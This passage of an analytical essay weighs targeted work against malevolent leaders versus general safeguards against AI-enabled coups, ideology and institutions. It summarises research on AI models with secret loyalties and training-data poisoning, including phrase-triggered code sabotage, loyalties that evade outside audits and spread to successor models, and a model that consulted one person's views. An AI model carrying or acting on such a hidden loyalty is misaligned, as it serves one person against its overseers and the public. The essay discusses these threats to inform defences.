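Her more convincing argument is that a modest amount of research would show whether such measures could work. This could justify a review of the existing evidence and a survey of public attitudes, which would cost little, but not heavy spending on a test before anyone knows that one is possible.

According to Harris's essay, Stefan Torges thinks malevolence is easier to work on than other s-risks, because people already recognise the problem, many of them might support the work, and researchers can get feedback on whether it is succeeding. This is a low standard, however, since many other s-risks involve technology that doesn't exist yet.

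### Political reform

Political reform avoids the problem of measurement, because it makes it harder for ruthless people to win power even if nobody can identify them. Althaus and Baumann suggest promoting democracy, making politics less combative, reforming elections and choosing more women as leaders, since strongly elevated dark traits are more common in men. They also note that choosing officials by lot would give a country leaders who were, on average, no more malevolent than its people.

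They think that many of the best political measures, such as the separation of powers, are already in place, and that many people already work on promoting democracy. Althaus later wrote that he wanted a high-quality report on how to reduce polarisation and protect democracy in the United States, and that he might make grants in the area. This suggests that he did not yet have a strong list of promising grants. Although political reform can make a difference, an extra donation may add little.

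### Genetic selection

Althaus and Baumann also considered selecting embryos that are less likely to grow into psychopathic or sadistic adults. Clinics can already choose among embryos created by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and future methods might allow much stronger selection. Althaus and Baumann did not advocate genetic enhancement. They mainly worried that if someone used it to create extraordinarily intelligent people, any malevolent ones could be exceptionally dangerous.

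Althaus and Baumann considered it premature to advocate publicly for embryo selection against dark traits because of the dangers. A totalitarian government could call rebelliousness an "antisocial tendency" and select against it, and people in power could use the technology to stay there. Even well-meant selection could go too far, since very trusting people are easy to exploit and some narcissism may help an entrepreneur. They therefore preferred to avoid only embryos with extreme scores, such as those above the 99th percentile for dark traits, so that the average would change little.

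Embryo selection also has a technical limit. Genes account for about 30 to 50% of the differences in adult personality, but this includes effects that depend on particular combinations of genes. Clinics would rank embryos by adding up the small separate effects of many genetic variants, which can capture only the additive part of heritability. Althaus and Baumann think this part is low for personality.

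For example, suppose genes account for 40% of the differences in a trait, but their additive effects account for only 10%. Even a perfect score of this kind would have a correlation of 0.32 with the trait (the square root of 0.10), compared with 0.63 if all the genetic influence were additive. Real scores are much worse, because studies linking genes to personality are still weak even with very large samples.

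Selection would also be slow. A child born today is unlikely to run a government or an AI company for at least 25 years, and anyone who gains control of transformative AI before then has already been born. Selection could still matter if enhancement becomes common before such AI arrives, but it would not affect current leaders.

### Journalism, whistleblowers and training

Althaus has since moved from technological ideas to ordinary methods such as investigative journalism, prizes or legal funding for whistleblowers, and training. Journalists and whistleblowers can expose what someone has done without proving what kind of person they are, and leaders cannot prevent this simply by refusing to take part, as they could with a personality test.

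There is good evidence that journalism can have large effects. In November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published details of the finances of Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm. His exchange FTX, which was defrauding its customers, went bankrupt nine days later. Althaus's own example is Kelsey Piper's 2024 report that departing OpenAI employees risked losing their shares if they criticised the company, after which OpenAI dropped the terms. However, people remember successful investigations more easily than failed ones.

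*Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* (rosehadshar, 2026) argues that control of information has played a significant role in past coups and in the decline of democracies. This suggests that a free press can obstruct a would-be dictator, but the evidence is indirect, since the post isn't specifically about malevolent people, and it is only a half-hour sketch of the optimistic case. Reporting may matter most before a party has chosen its candidate, because afterwards most of its supporters will stay loyal whatever they read.

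Financial rewards seem to bring whistleblowers forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them a share of the penalties that result from their information, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2012. But it rewards only reports of securities law violations, and an employee who sees a chief executive humiliate staff, or quietly gain sole control of an AI system, may have no violation to report. A prize or legal fund could help such a person, but nobody is known to have tested one for this purpose.

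Training has the weakest evidence. Clare Diane quotes a review of nonprofit scandals in which the reviewers found that all the preventive measures studied, such as audits and internal controls, were aimed at organisations. They thought that training staff could help, but reported no studies of it. Teaching people to judge others by their manner would probably fail, since analysts who judge truthfulness from nonverbal behaviour are right only about 54% of the time, according to research cited by Rassin and colleagues.

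Teaching people which explanations to consider may be more useful. Four people told the researcher Spencer Greenberg that Bankman-Fried might plausibly lack normal guilt and empathy, but they seemed not to have considered the idea until Greenberg raised it. However, they were judging him after the fraud came to light, when the idea was much easier to believe.

Trained observers, like a test, would produce many false positives. If they noticed 80% of malevolent colleagues and wrongly suspected 10% of the others, only about one suspicion in seven would be correct. A workshop would therefore need to teach people to respond to suspicions by keeping records, checking claims and limiting what one person can do alone, and to accuse someone only when there is evidence of misconduct.

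## The view that work on concentrated power already covers it

Another reason work on malevolence has stayed small may be that people who work on concentrated power already do most of what a separate field would do. A malevolent person needs power to do lasting harm, so whatever stops anyone from seizing control through AI also stops malevolent people. A rule that limits what one person can do alone restrains a cruel chief executive and an ordinary one alike, and nobody has to measure anyone's character to apply it.

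Staff at 80,000 Hours have set their priorities roughly this way. Rose Hadshar (2025), in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, puts the use of AI to concentrate power among the world's most pressing problems. She thinks people willing to seize power quite likely have other bad traits, and that some might actively want to cause harm. 80,000 Hours staff recommend work on malevolent actors only "sometimes", because they know of fewer good opportunities there. Their further reading on malevolent actors includes interviews about AI-enabled coups and the theft of AI models.

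### Research on AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote the central work in this area, the 2025 report *AI-enabled coups*, at Forethought. They think that leaders of advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy. They focus on AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

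Like the writers on malevolence, they start from a ruler's need for helpers who may refuse. A coup also depends on what people expect of one another, since soldiers tend to join if they think the other units will. *Extreme power concentration*, a 2026 overview on the forum LessWrong that shares the 80,000 Hours title, lists what protects democracies from coups: a government that people regard as legitimate, several officials who can each block a decision, and professional norms. All of these work because a plotter needs many people to cooperate, but enough loyal machines would remove that need.

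Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier.

| Danger | How it could lead to a coup | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to a leader | A head of state has military AI trained to obey them rather than the law | Train AI to follow the law, and divide control of military AI so that no one person commands enough of it for a coup |
| Secret loyalty | An AI company's leader, or a foreign spy, trains AI that appears to work normally but serves one person | Audit models for hidden loyalties, and tighten security inside the company |
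| Exclusive access | A few people keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup or hack military systems | Share access with legislators, auditors and other trusted groups, and require companies to disclose what their AI can do |

A secret loyalty could spread without further effort by the plotter. If AI systems help to build their successors, a disloyal system could pass its loyalty on to them, until systems that shared it were running in government and the army. The plotter might not need many of them. Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

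Requiring several people's consent is the safeguard that most clearly protects against malevolent people. Suppose 2% of the people who might hold the keys to a powerful AI system are malevolent. If three keyholders must all agree, and their characters are unrelated, the chance that all three are malevolent is 0.02³, or eight in a million. This doesn't require anyone to identify the malevolent people. The chance of failure would be much higher if one leader appointed all three, or if two ordinary keyholders were afraid of a malevolent third.

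Later research has focused on secret loyalties. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) deals with attackers who plant examples in a model's training data so that the model later helps them seize power. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into openly available models, and that auditors who can only question a model from outside fail to detect them. The paper also mentions a widely available model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

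Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises a plan for studying secret loyalties in AI models. The researchers classify loyalties by how broad the trigger is and how much freedom the model has. A model with a narrow loyalty might insert a flaw into code whenever a certain phrase appears, while one with a broad loyalty would judge for itself when and how to help its master. The researchers want to build examples of both kinds and see whether existing defences catch them. They also want to know whether a hidden loyalty would survive the training that turns a model into a safety filter, and whether developers could remove a loyalty after finding it.

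None of this work requires knowing the plotter's character. An audit that finds a hidden loyalty to a sadist would also find one to a well-meaning executive. Such an audit differs from the Center on Long-Term Risk's experiments on spite and sadism in AI because a secret loyalty serves a particular person, which gives investigators something specific to look for.

A 2026 forum post, *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, applies the danger of exclusive access to an existing model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which finds and exploits software flaws at scale without human help. Its main concern is that once armies deploy fully autonomous weapons, a person with this kind of AI could disable or take over enough of them to decide a constitutional crisis. No army yet depends on such weapons to that extent, so there is still time to build in safeguards.

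Few people do this work. 80,000 Hours staff know of a few dozen who work on reducing the risk of AI-enabled power concentration, and the LessWrong overview estimates that perhaps a dozen do so full-time. So even if the safeguards would stop malevolent people, too few people may be developing them. That would be a reason to hire more people to work on coups, but not by itself a reason to create a separate field for malevolence.

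### Who pays for coup research

Little public money went to work on concentrated power before late 2025. As of that September, the only public grant round that 80,000 Hours staff knew of was a $4 million programme, though more money was available privately. This was probably the Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, which offered up to that amount and supported 13 projects. The institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, expected to give each project between $100,000 and $500,000.

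The projects cover more than coups. Journalists at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* are investigating how AI developers gain influence over politics and the military. CalMatters and The Markup, two American news organisations, are tracking AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions. Formation Research is building a model to forecast how likely power is to become permanently fixed in a few hands. Another project is an index of how much AI helps governments become more authoritarian. The projects study power, money and laws rather than leaders' characters.

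Forethought has raised more than the whole programme. *Research on how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems*, its appeal to donors, reports that it raised $5.2 million in 12 months from private donors and institutions. It planned to spend $4.1 million in 2026 on about 13 staff, or $5.1 million on 16 if donations allowed. This money also pays for research on other subjects, such as AI character, space governance and deals with AI systems. If a quarter of the smaller budget went to research on coups, which is only a guess, that would be about $1 million, the top of the estimated range for all dedicated work on malevolent people.

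Large funders may support this work more than their grant lists show. Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, have both recommended Forethought to others. Neel Nanda, who recommended a grant to Forethought through the funding platform Manifund, wrote that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, endorsed Forethought but could not fund it directly. Longview has also published a request for proposals on extreme power concentration.

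David Althaus, a founder of the malevolence field, was one of the four people who founded Macroscopic Ventures, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026). Within AI safety, Macroscopic focuses on preventing misuse, on the welfare of AI systems, and on cooperation between them. Its AI money therefore goes mostly to work adjacent to malevolence. This fits the view that adjacent work covers the problem, but it is weak evidence because it is unclear how much say Althaus has over the grants.

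### Information security and compute governance

Information security and compute governance also protect against malevolent people indirectly. Security teams often think about outside hackers and employees who might take bribes. Hadshar also wants these teams to prevent tampering by company insiders, because an insider would have to interfere with training to give a model a secret loyalty.

Compute governance could stop a hostile group from training a powerful AI of its own. Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, includes certified data centres and controls built into AI hardware among his priorities, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. But whoever runs such controls gains power over everyone who wants to build advanced AI. Building data centres in democracies outside the United States, as Hadshar suggests, would spread out some of that power.

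### A worked comparison

Some invented numbers can illustrate the argument that general safeguards are enough. Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody seizes power through AI, and a 20% chance that anyone who does so is malevolent. The harm is 100 if the person is malevolent and 30 if not. The average harm from a seizure is then 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 30 = 44, and the expected harm is 0.05 × 44 = 2.2.

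A general safeguard, such as dividing control of military AI, makes any seizure of power less likely. If it cuts the 5% chance by a fifth, to 4%, expected harm falls by 0.44, to 1.76. Targeted work makes it less likely that the person who seizes power is malevolent. If it cuts the 20% chance by a fifth, to 16%, expected harm falls by only 0.14, to 2.06. The table repeats the calculation for greater harms from a malevolent ruler.

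| Harm if the seizer is malevolent | Expected harm | Saving from the general safeguard | Saving from targeted work | Targeted work is better value if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 32% as much |
| 1,000 | 11.2 | 2.24 | 1.94 | 87% as much |
| 10,000 | 101.2 | 20.24 | 19.94 | 99% as much |

The general safeguard saves more in every row, and always by 0.30. To see why, let *p* be the chance of a seizure, *q* the chance that the seizer is malevolent, *M* the harm if so and *N* the harm if not. Expected harm is *p*[*N* + *q*(*M* − *N*)]. If each kind of work cuts its own chance by the same fraction *f*, the general safeguard's advantage is

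*fp*[*N* + *q*(*M* − *N*)] − *fpq*(*M* − *N*) = *fpN*

If general safeguards cut the risk of any seizure of power by the same proportion as targeted work cuts the risk of a malevolent one, general safeguards do more good whenever a seizure by someone who isn't malevolent would do any harm. This holds however terrible the malevolent ruler would be. The case for targeted work therefore has to rest on its costing less, or on general safeguards failing in some way that the formula leaves out.

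The formula may slightly undervalue targeted work, because it assumes that someone else seizes power in the malevolent person's place. If keeping a malevolent person out of an AI company prevented the seizure, cutting such seizures by a fifth would save 0.20 instead of 0.14 in the first row, which is still less than half of what the general safeguard saves.

The 20% is ten times the rate of clinical psychopathy or narcissism in the general population, which is about 2%. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson argues that people vary greatly in how moral they are and that those willing to take over the world are more likely to have dark traits, which is a reason to expect a large difference. *What is malevolence?* reaches a similar conclusion about people in power, but nobody has a sample of people who seized power with AI. Raising the share to 50% in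 the first row increases the savings to 0.65 for the general safeguard and 0.35 for targeted work, so targeted work would be better value if it cost less than 54% as much as the safeguard.

General safeguards also have benefits that the table omits. Hadshar points out that auditing a model's goals makes it harder for both people and AI systems to tamper with those goals. An audit funded to prevent dictatorship could therefore also reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Character checks on executives would reduce that risk only indirectly.

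### Power that nobody seizes

The comparison counts only seizures, but power could also become concentrated lawfully. If AI systems replace most workers, more income will go to company owners and less to employees. A government that gets most of its tax revenue from a few AI companies would have less reason to please its voters. One company might grow richer than the rest of the world combined. In an interview recorded in December 2025, Hadshar told Qureshi that gradual changes like these could be as dangerous as a deliberate seizure. Researchers disagree about which to fear more, according to *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing the 80,000 Hours article. Among those who worry most about seizures, some expect the threat to come from an AI company's chief executive and others from a head of state.

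Safeguards against coups would not stop someone from gaining concentrated power lawfully, and a great deal would then depend on who that person was. Work on character would apply to these people as well as to usurpers. Suppose that 10% of those who gain such power lawfully are malevolent, half the share among usurpers, and that the harms are the same as before. Targeted work that cut both shares by a fifth would match the general safeguard only if lawful concentration had at least a 21% chance. If a malevolent ruler's harm were 1,000, a chance of about 1.5% would be enough.

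This reply is therefore strong for people who think a malevolent ruler would be far worse than an ordinary one. It is strongest if the economic forces are too powerful to resist, a possibility Hadshar takes seriously. General measures would then achieve little, and choosing better people would be one of the few options left.

However, the calculation assumes that general work does nothing about lawful concentration of power, when much of it does address the problem. Hadshar's proposals include giving many people access to the best AI, and writing contracts between governments and AI companies so that neither gains too much influence. One project funded by the Future of Life Institute will help US agencies decide when national security should affect competition cases against AI companies. Targeted work is also less useful here than the calculation implies, because the people who gain power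 lawfully include founders who control their own companies, and nobody can make them take a personality test. A shareholder or journalist can still ask what such a founder is like, but the founder may already control the company by the time the answer matters.

### Safeguards and the people who run them

Many of the people the safeguards are meant to restrain would also have to adopt them. Davidson and colleagues name leaders of AI projects and heads of state as the people most likely to stage a coup, and AI companies decide how to train their models while governments decide how to regulate them. Forethought staff plan to work with AI companies on safeguards against power grabs. A company head who intended to seize power could accept these safeguards in public and remove them later. Hadshar acknowledges that people in authority might drop protections that get in their way.

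Oversight can also move power to another dangerous person. Government supervision makes a coup by an AI company harder, but it may make one by officials easier. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of interest* raises the concern that a company might do what the president's staff want without being asked, to get government approval for its models sooner. The essay compares this with the White House's pressure on social media companies over what their users posted. An appeals court ruled that this pressure was unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. Biased or secretly loyal AI would be much harder to detect than an official's emails to a social media company.

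Failures of this kind could favour malevolent people in particular. Someone with ordinary scruples may stop at a legal barrier that a ruthless person would ignore or dismantle. In the worked example, the 5% chance of seizure consists of 4% by someone who isn't malevolent and 1% by someone who is. If a safeguard deters a quarter of the non-malevolent seizures and none of the malevolent ones, the total chance still falls by a fifth, to 4%, but the saving is only 0.30, and the malevolent share rises from 20% to 25%.

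The flawed general safeguard still saves more than targeted work if a malevolent ruler's harm is 100. Targeted work saves more once that harm passes 180, which is six times the harm done by an ordinary usurper. At 1,000, targeted work saves 1.94, more than six times as much as the general safeguard.

This reply has two weaknesses, though. Malevolent people can also sabotage targeted measures, probably more easily, because a leader can refuse or abolish a personality test. And good general safeguards are designed to withstand a hostile insider. The LessWrong overview suggests requiring several people to authorise important actions, and even using AI systems with different allegiances to check one another. The research on coups assumes a plotter who lies and breaks rules, unlike governance work meant to prevent carelessness.

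The reply is therefore most useful as advice on designing general safeguards. Designers should assume that the person at the top will try to remove each protection, and should put control over some of them out of that person's reach before they are needed.

### How much worse a malevolent ruler would be

Suffering-focused people may consider a sadist's permanent rule thousands of times worse than an ordinary dictator's. As the table shows, the two kinds of work then prevent closer amounts of harm, but a general safeguard still prevents more because it also prevents the sadist's rule. When the ratio is very high, small differences in cost or reliability can decide which kind of work is better.

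There are reasons both for and against expecting a high ratio. In the Forethought essay on human takeover, Davidson connects sadism and revenge with the risk of astronomical suffering, and leans towards thinking that rule by a human who seized power would be worse than rule by an AI that did. But he notes that people with dark traits often harm others to get something. A ruler with secure power and enormous wealth would have less to gain from mistreating anyone.

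Hadshar makes a similar point about dictators in general, who often torture dissidents to stay in power. Once nobody could remove them, they would have no practical reason to continue, but spite and fanatical ideology would remain as motives. An ordinary dictator might therefore become much milder while a sadist stayed just as cruel, which would raise the ratio. The ratio would rise less for a merely manipulative ruler, whose cruelty was mostly a means to power.

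A ratio based on sadists should not be applied to all malevolent people. Suppose that one in ten malevolent usurpers is a sadist who would do 1,000 units of harm, and that the rest would do 100. The average is then 190. Cutting the chance of a seizure by a fifth would prevent an expected 0.62 units of harm, and cutting the malevolent share by a fifth would prevent 0.32. Targeted work would be better value only if it cost less than about half as much as the general safeguard. Reducing only the share of sadists would be harder, since it would require finding the one usurper in 50 who is a sadist.

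A suffering-focused person could reject the algebra altogether by disputing its assumption that rule by an ordinary usurper is harmful. A single secure ruler might end the competition that pushes AI companies to neglect safety, and might prevent wars between great powers. If someone counted such a ruler as a benefit of 10 instead of a harm of 30, targeted work would save 0.22 in the first row and the general safeguard only 0.12. 80,000 Hours staff are unsure whether concentrated power would make the other risks from AI better or worse, but still think extreme concentration would probably be bad. Anyone building a programme on this argument would have to be quite confident of the benefits, because being wrong would mean tolerating a harmful coup.

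### Whether targeted work is cheaper

Targeted work has cost very little so far, but that doesn't show it is good value. To show that it is better value, its supporters would need to estimate how much a project would reduce the influence of malevolent people and what it would cost. None of the dedicated publications provides such an estimate.

General work on concentrated power has not met this standard either. Serhat, a commenter on Forethought's appeal, asked what evidence established how likely the different routes to a coup were, and how anyone could test whether the proposed safeguards reduce the danger. Researchers can measure whether an audit finds a loyalty they planted themselves, while no one can yet do a comparable check on a test of malevolence in powerful people. But researchers cannot measure how much such an audit reduces the chance of a coup.

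Another invented example shows how little targeted work might have to achieve to match the value of broader work. Suppose that spending $4 million on safeguards against coups cuts the chance of a seizure by 1%, from 5% to 4.95%. With the original harms, this reduces expected harm by 0.022. A targeted project costing $150,000, about the price of one researcher for a year, would be equally cost-effective if it cut the malevolent share by about 0.12%, from 20% to 19.98%. That seems easy to achieve, but a review of the evidence on personality tests would not cut the share at all unless some institution used its findings.

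Some of the cheapest measures, such as investigative journalism and support for whistleblowers, are also not specific to malevolence. Hadshar proposes stronger whistleblower protection to stop company insiders from conspiring, and the Future of Life Institute already pays journalists to investigate AI developers. If a reporter exposes an executive's plan to take sole control of an AI system, the work is about as useful whether its donor was worried about malevolent people or about coups. But work chosen for other reasons is unlikely to always be the best protection against malevolent people.

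Screening the people who control general safeguards would add little where several of them must agree, because that requirement already removes almost all the danger that a test could remove. If three independent people must all agree and 2% of candidates are malevolent, the chance that all three are malevolent is eight in a million. Halving the share of malevolent candidates would lower it to one in a million. Such screening is practical because auditors and security officers, unlike founders and presidents, apply for their posts, so an employer can refuse anyone who won't take a test. It would matter far more where one person can act alone, but that person can usually refuse to be screened.

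## The view that ideology and institutions matter more than personality

Personality tests for executives and rules that divide control of military AI both target the person who might seize power. Another view is that the person matters less than what a movement believes and how well a country's institutions restrain that movement. On this view, work on malevolence has stayed small because it addresses the wrong cause.

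The best argument for this view is that mass killing clusters in particular times and places, even though every country has some cruel and callous people and their number probably changes little from one decade to the next. The Nazi party won 2.6% of the German vote in 1928 and 37% in July 1932. Germans had not become much more sadistic in four years, so sadism alone can't explain the increase. But millions of them had lost their jobs, and many no longer trusted their young democracy.

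Dictators also need followers, most of whom are not malevolent. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay that Althaus and his colleagues published after *What is malevolence?*, describes many leaders of fanatical movements as malignant narcissists, but many of the followers as ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty. Other followers give in to group pressure or see a chance to get ahead.

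Institutions affect how far such a movement can go. An autocrat who wants total control mainly has to strengthen existing controls, while a would-be dictator in a democracy must first dismantle courts, elections and a free press. Korea offers a rough natural experiment. North and South Koreans were one people until the mid-20th century, so their personalities probably differed little at first. South Koreans are now more than 20 times richer, and North Korea runs political prison camps. The comparison can't separate the effect of the North's institutions from that of its ideology or the Kim family, but a difference in the population's character is unlikely to explain why the two countries diverged.

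### Fanaticism and mass killing since 1800

Althaus and his co-writers define ideological fanaticism by its dogmatic certainty, division of humanity into good and evil camps, and readiness to use any means. They list 116 events since 1800 in which mass violence killed more than 100,000 people. The ten worst caused 68% of the 266 million total deaths. They judge fanaticism a major driver of eight of the ten, including the Taiping Rebellion in China and the killings under Hitler, Stalin and Mao. The exceptions are the First World War and King Leopold's rule of the Congo, where they still see some influence from nationalism and colonial racism.

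They also sorted the deaths by type of regime and by motive.

| Responsible | Deaths | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Totalitarian regimes | 153 million | 60% |
| Authoritarian regimes | 76 million | 30% |
| Democracies | – | Under 3% |
| Fanatical actors, in any type of regime | 174 million | 69% |
| Non-fanatical actors, in any type of regime | 40 million | 16% |

The first three rows overlap with the last two, since totalitarian regimes caused 138 million of the 174 million deaths by fanatical actors. The two motives together account for 85% of deaths, and the rest are presumably mixed or unclear cases.

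The writers say they are not historians and are unsure about many of these classifications. The death tolls are uncertain, especially for the Dungan Revolt in 19th-century China. They also had to choose how to group events, and could have listed the Second World War once instead of three times. They left out accidental famines, and because the list begins in 1800, it omits most of the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, which each killed more than 15 million people. They are still confident that fanaticism contributed to most of the deaths. The percentages partly support this, because the fanatical share would fall below half only if about 48 million deaths moved out of that category, more than twice the roughly 20 million deaths in the Taiping Rebellion.

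The definition of fanaticism causes a bigger problem, because almost anyone who deliberately kills 100,000 people shows one of its three marks, a readiness to use any means. The classification therefore depends on judging how certain the killers were and how much they hated their victims, which is difficult a century or more later.

The figures also can't show that ideology matters more than character. The writers use "major driver" to mean one of the few most important causes, and they list leaders' personalities among the others, along with economic instability and competition for power. Hitler, Stalin and Mao were all fanatical and, in the writers' judgement, high in dark traits, so their crimes are evidence for both explanations. Testing one against the other would require cases where only one applies, such as fanatical movements with kind leaders.

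Conquerors can also kill on a huge scale without much ideology. The Mongols tolerated many religions and wanted an empire more than converts. A programme against fanaticism might therefore miss a conqueror like Genghis Khan. For longtermists, this omission may be less serious than it looks, because a conqueror who only wants territory has no reason to keep anyone in pain after winning.

### A survey about eternal punishment

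Unlike the earlier essays on malevolence, the fanaticism essay includes new data. Althaus and his colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries to find out how many would support extreme, endless punishment. They analysed only the 1,084 people (about 35%) who met their inclusion criteria.

One question asked whether, if hell did not exist, people should create it to make evil people suffer forever. Two others asked about wanting such a system of punishment and about creating one. Participants answered on a seven-point scale, and a score of five or more counted as agreement. Agreement counted as consistent only if the same person also chose "forever" when asked how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said in a separate question that at least 1% of humanity deserved this.

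| Question | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| People should create hell if it does not exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| Would want such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| Would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

The extra conditions filter out people who agree with everything or click at random. A random clicker would agree with the first question 43% of the time, but would usually fail at least one of the others. Althaus commented that in an earlier pilot with a single question, 22% of the religious participants at least tentatively agreed with creating a hell for sinners. The full survey's figures are not directly comparable because it included atheists and used different wording.

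The answers show that support for endless torture, at least as an idea, extends beyond a tiny fringe and beyond religious people. The high figures came from China, which is mostly non-religious, and two mostly Muslim countries, while Pakistan, also mostly Muslim, was close to the UK. This suggests that religion alone explains little, though translation may have changed the questions' meaning.

These answers are much weaker evidence of what anyone would do. The question is abstract, agreeing has no consequences, and the writers hope that few participants would act on their answers. The participants came from online panels, are not representative of their countries and may have hurried to earn more per hour. If the six samples were about equal in size, each had around 180 people, so a result of 12% has a margin of error of nearly five points before accounting for any of these biases. *Alignment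 to evil*, a later forum post, apparently cites the same survey for the claim that a tenth of people say they want to create an eternal hell. A safer reading is that roughly a tenth of one filtered online sample gave that answer.

Even a small share could matter if one of these people controlled a superintelligent AI. The writers know of no serious theologian who has proposed building a hell, and most believers would probably think it blasphemous. The writers worry about a person who misreads scripture, or uses it to excuse a wish to hurt people, and has the technology to act on it.

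### Leaders who died in office

Individual leaders could also change what happens to a country. This is hard to test because countries often replace their leaders when things go badly, so a change in fortune may cause the change of leader. Jones and Olken's *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005) avoids this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy.

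Jones and Olken's data included 105 national leaders who died in office between 1945 and 2000. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because a failing economy might prompt an assassination. They had enough economic data for 57 of the remaining deaths. For each, they compared average economic growth in the five years before the death with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

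If leaders made no difference, growth should change across these deaths only as much as it normally fluctuates. Let *J* be the actual variance of the changes divided by the variance expected from ordinary fluctuations. Then, if successive leaders are unrelated in quality,

*J* = 1 + *Tθ*² ÷ *σ*²

where *T* is the five years, *σ* is the usual yearly fluctuation in growth (about 6 percentage points), and *θ* is the effect on yearly growth of a leader one standard deviation better than average. Without any effect of leaders, *J* would be 1. It was 1.31, which gives a *θ* of 6 × √(0.31 ÷ 5), or about 1.5 percentage points a year. An economy that grew by 2% a year under an average leader would be 22% larger after ten years. Under a leader one standard deviation better, it would be 41% larger.

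In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. In Mozambique, it averaged −7.7% under Samora Machel and 2.4% after he died. Growth fell in some countries after a leader's death, and the average change across all 57 deaths was close to zero. As a check, the economists repeated the analysis as if each death had happened five or six years earlier, and found no unusual changes.

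The deaths of autocratic leaders affected economic growth, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. In autocracies, a one-standard-deviation increase in leader quality raised growth by 2.1 percentage points a year. The effects were strongest in autocracies without political parties or a legislature. Jones and Olken conclude that leaders matter where other institutions are weak.

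This is strong evidence against the idea that larger forces determine events regardless of who leads, but it also supports the institutional view. Bad leaders do the most damage where nothing constrains them, so stronger institutions would reduce the harm without anyone having to judge a leader's character. Advanced AI could weaken that argument, because a president whose AI systems replaced officials and soldiers would face as few limits as an autocrat without a legislature, and the president's character would matter more.

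The study also can't separate character from ideology. "Leader quality" covers anything about a leader that affects growth, including skill and beliefs. Machel nationalised all private land, and his successor moved towards free markets, so the recovery may reflect the change of doctrine as much as the change of person. Growth also doesn't measure cruelty. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, but wars are so rare that 57 deaths may be too few to reveal a change.

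*Leader Value Added*, a later World Bank paper, estimates how much each national leader since 1950 contributed to growth. It starts from the premise that Jones and Olken's result provides little information about any particular leader. Screening has the same problem, because knowing that leaders differ is not enough to identify which candidate will be a bad one.

### Malevolent leaders and violent ideologies

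Althaus and Baumann's first reply to the ideological view is that malevolent people favour and shape violent ideologies. The fanaticism essay describes how this could work. A narcissist may invent a creed, or repackage an old one, that gives its founder a heroic role. Psychopathic and Machiavellian traits help that person rise through a violent movement. Devoted followers then overlook the leader's cruelty because they are certain the cause is right.

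The survey provides some support for this view. People who scored higher on sadism were more likely to want hell to be created, but the correlation was only 0.25, so sadism accounts for about 6% of the variation in answers. Correlations with questions about fanaticism were similar or slightly higher, from 0.26 to 0.37. Sadism and fanaticism therefore both seem to matter somewhat, but neither predicts the answers well.

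Stalin and Khrushchev shared an ideology but ruled differently, which is better evidence that character matters, though Khrushchev also inherited a secure state and had fewer rivals to fear.

Ideology is a practical target because fanatics often announce their views. Hitler published *Mein Kampf* in 1925, almost a decade before he took power, and Lenin called for a war of extermination in 1906. A sadist who wants high office has good reason to hide his sadism, but a fanatic has to share his creed to recruit followers. Voters and journalists can therefore judge a candidate's ideology without a personality test. Judging ideology would miss malevolent people who believe in nothing much, and the fanaticism essay gives serial killers such as Ted Bundy as examples of malevolent people without an ideology. It would also catch some fanatics who are not malevolent, many of whom would die for their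 cause, whereas malevolent people tend to be selfish.

### How crowded work on ideology and democracy is

Althaus and Baumann's second reply is that work against dangerous ideologies is already crowded. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* estimates that think tanks and research institutes spend between $10 million and $100 million a year on one part of this work, protecting democratic institutions. Its examples include V-Dem and Freedom House, which track how democratic countries are, and university centres at Stanford and Notre Dame.

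Yearly spending on democracy work is between ten and about 7,000 times the estimated spending on work specifically about malevolent people, a gap of two to nearly eight points on the 80,000 Hours scale for neglectedness. For an extra dollar to do as much good in democracy work as in work on malevolent people, the problem it addresses would have to be at least ten times as important or as responsive to effort.

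The $100 million estimate also covers a narrow range of spending. Divided among the tens of millions of people in Althaus and Baumann's estimate, it comes to a few dollars each per year, so their estimate must include activists, teachers, judges and others whose salaries don't come from think tanks. 80,000 Hours staff suggest counting some of the military spending of NATO countries, almost $1.2 trillion in 2023, since those countries have strong reasons to stop a totalitarian superpower.

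Yet the staff know of nobody who works entirely on totalitarianism that could last for millennia. They think hardly any existing institutions consider the worst route to it, in which a technological breakthrough makes large-scale conquest possible again. Research on that route is therefore almost as neglected as research on malevolent leaders. If protecting democracy counts as work on lasting tyranny, a fair comparison must also count it as adjacent work on malevolence.

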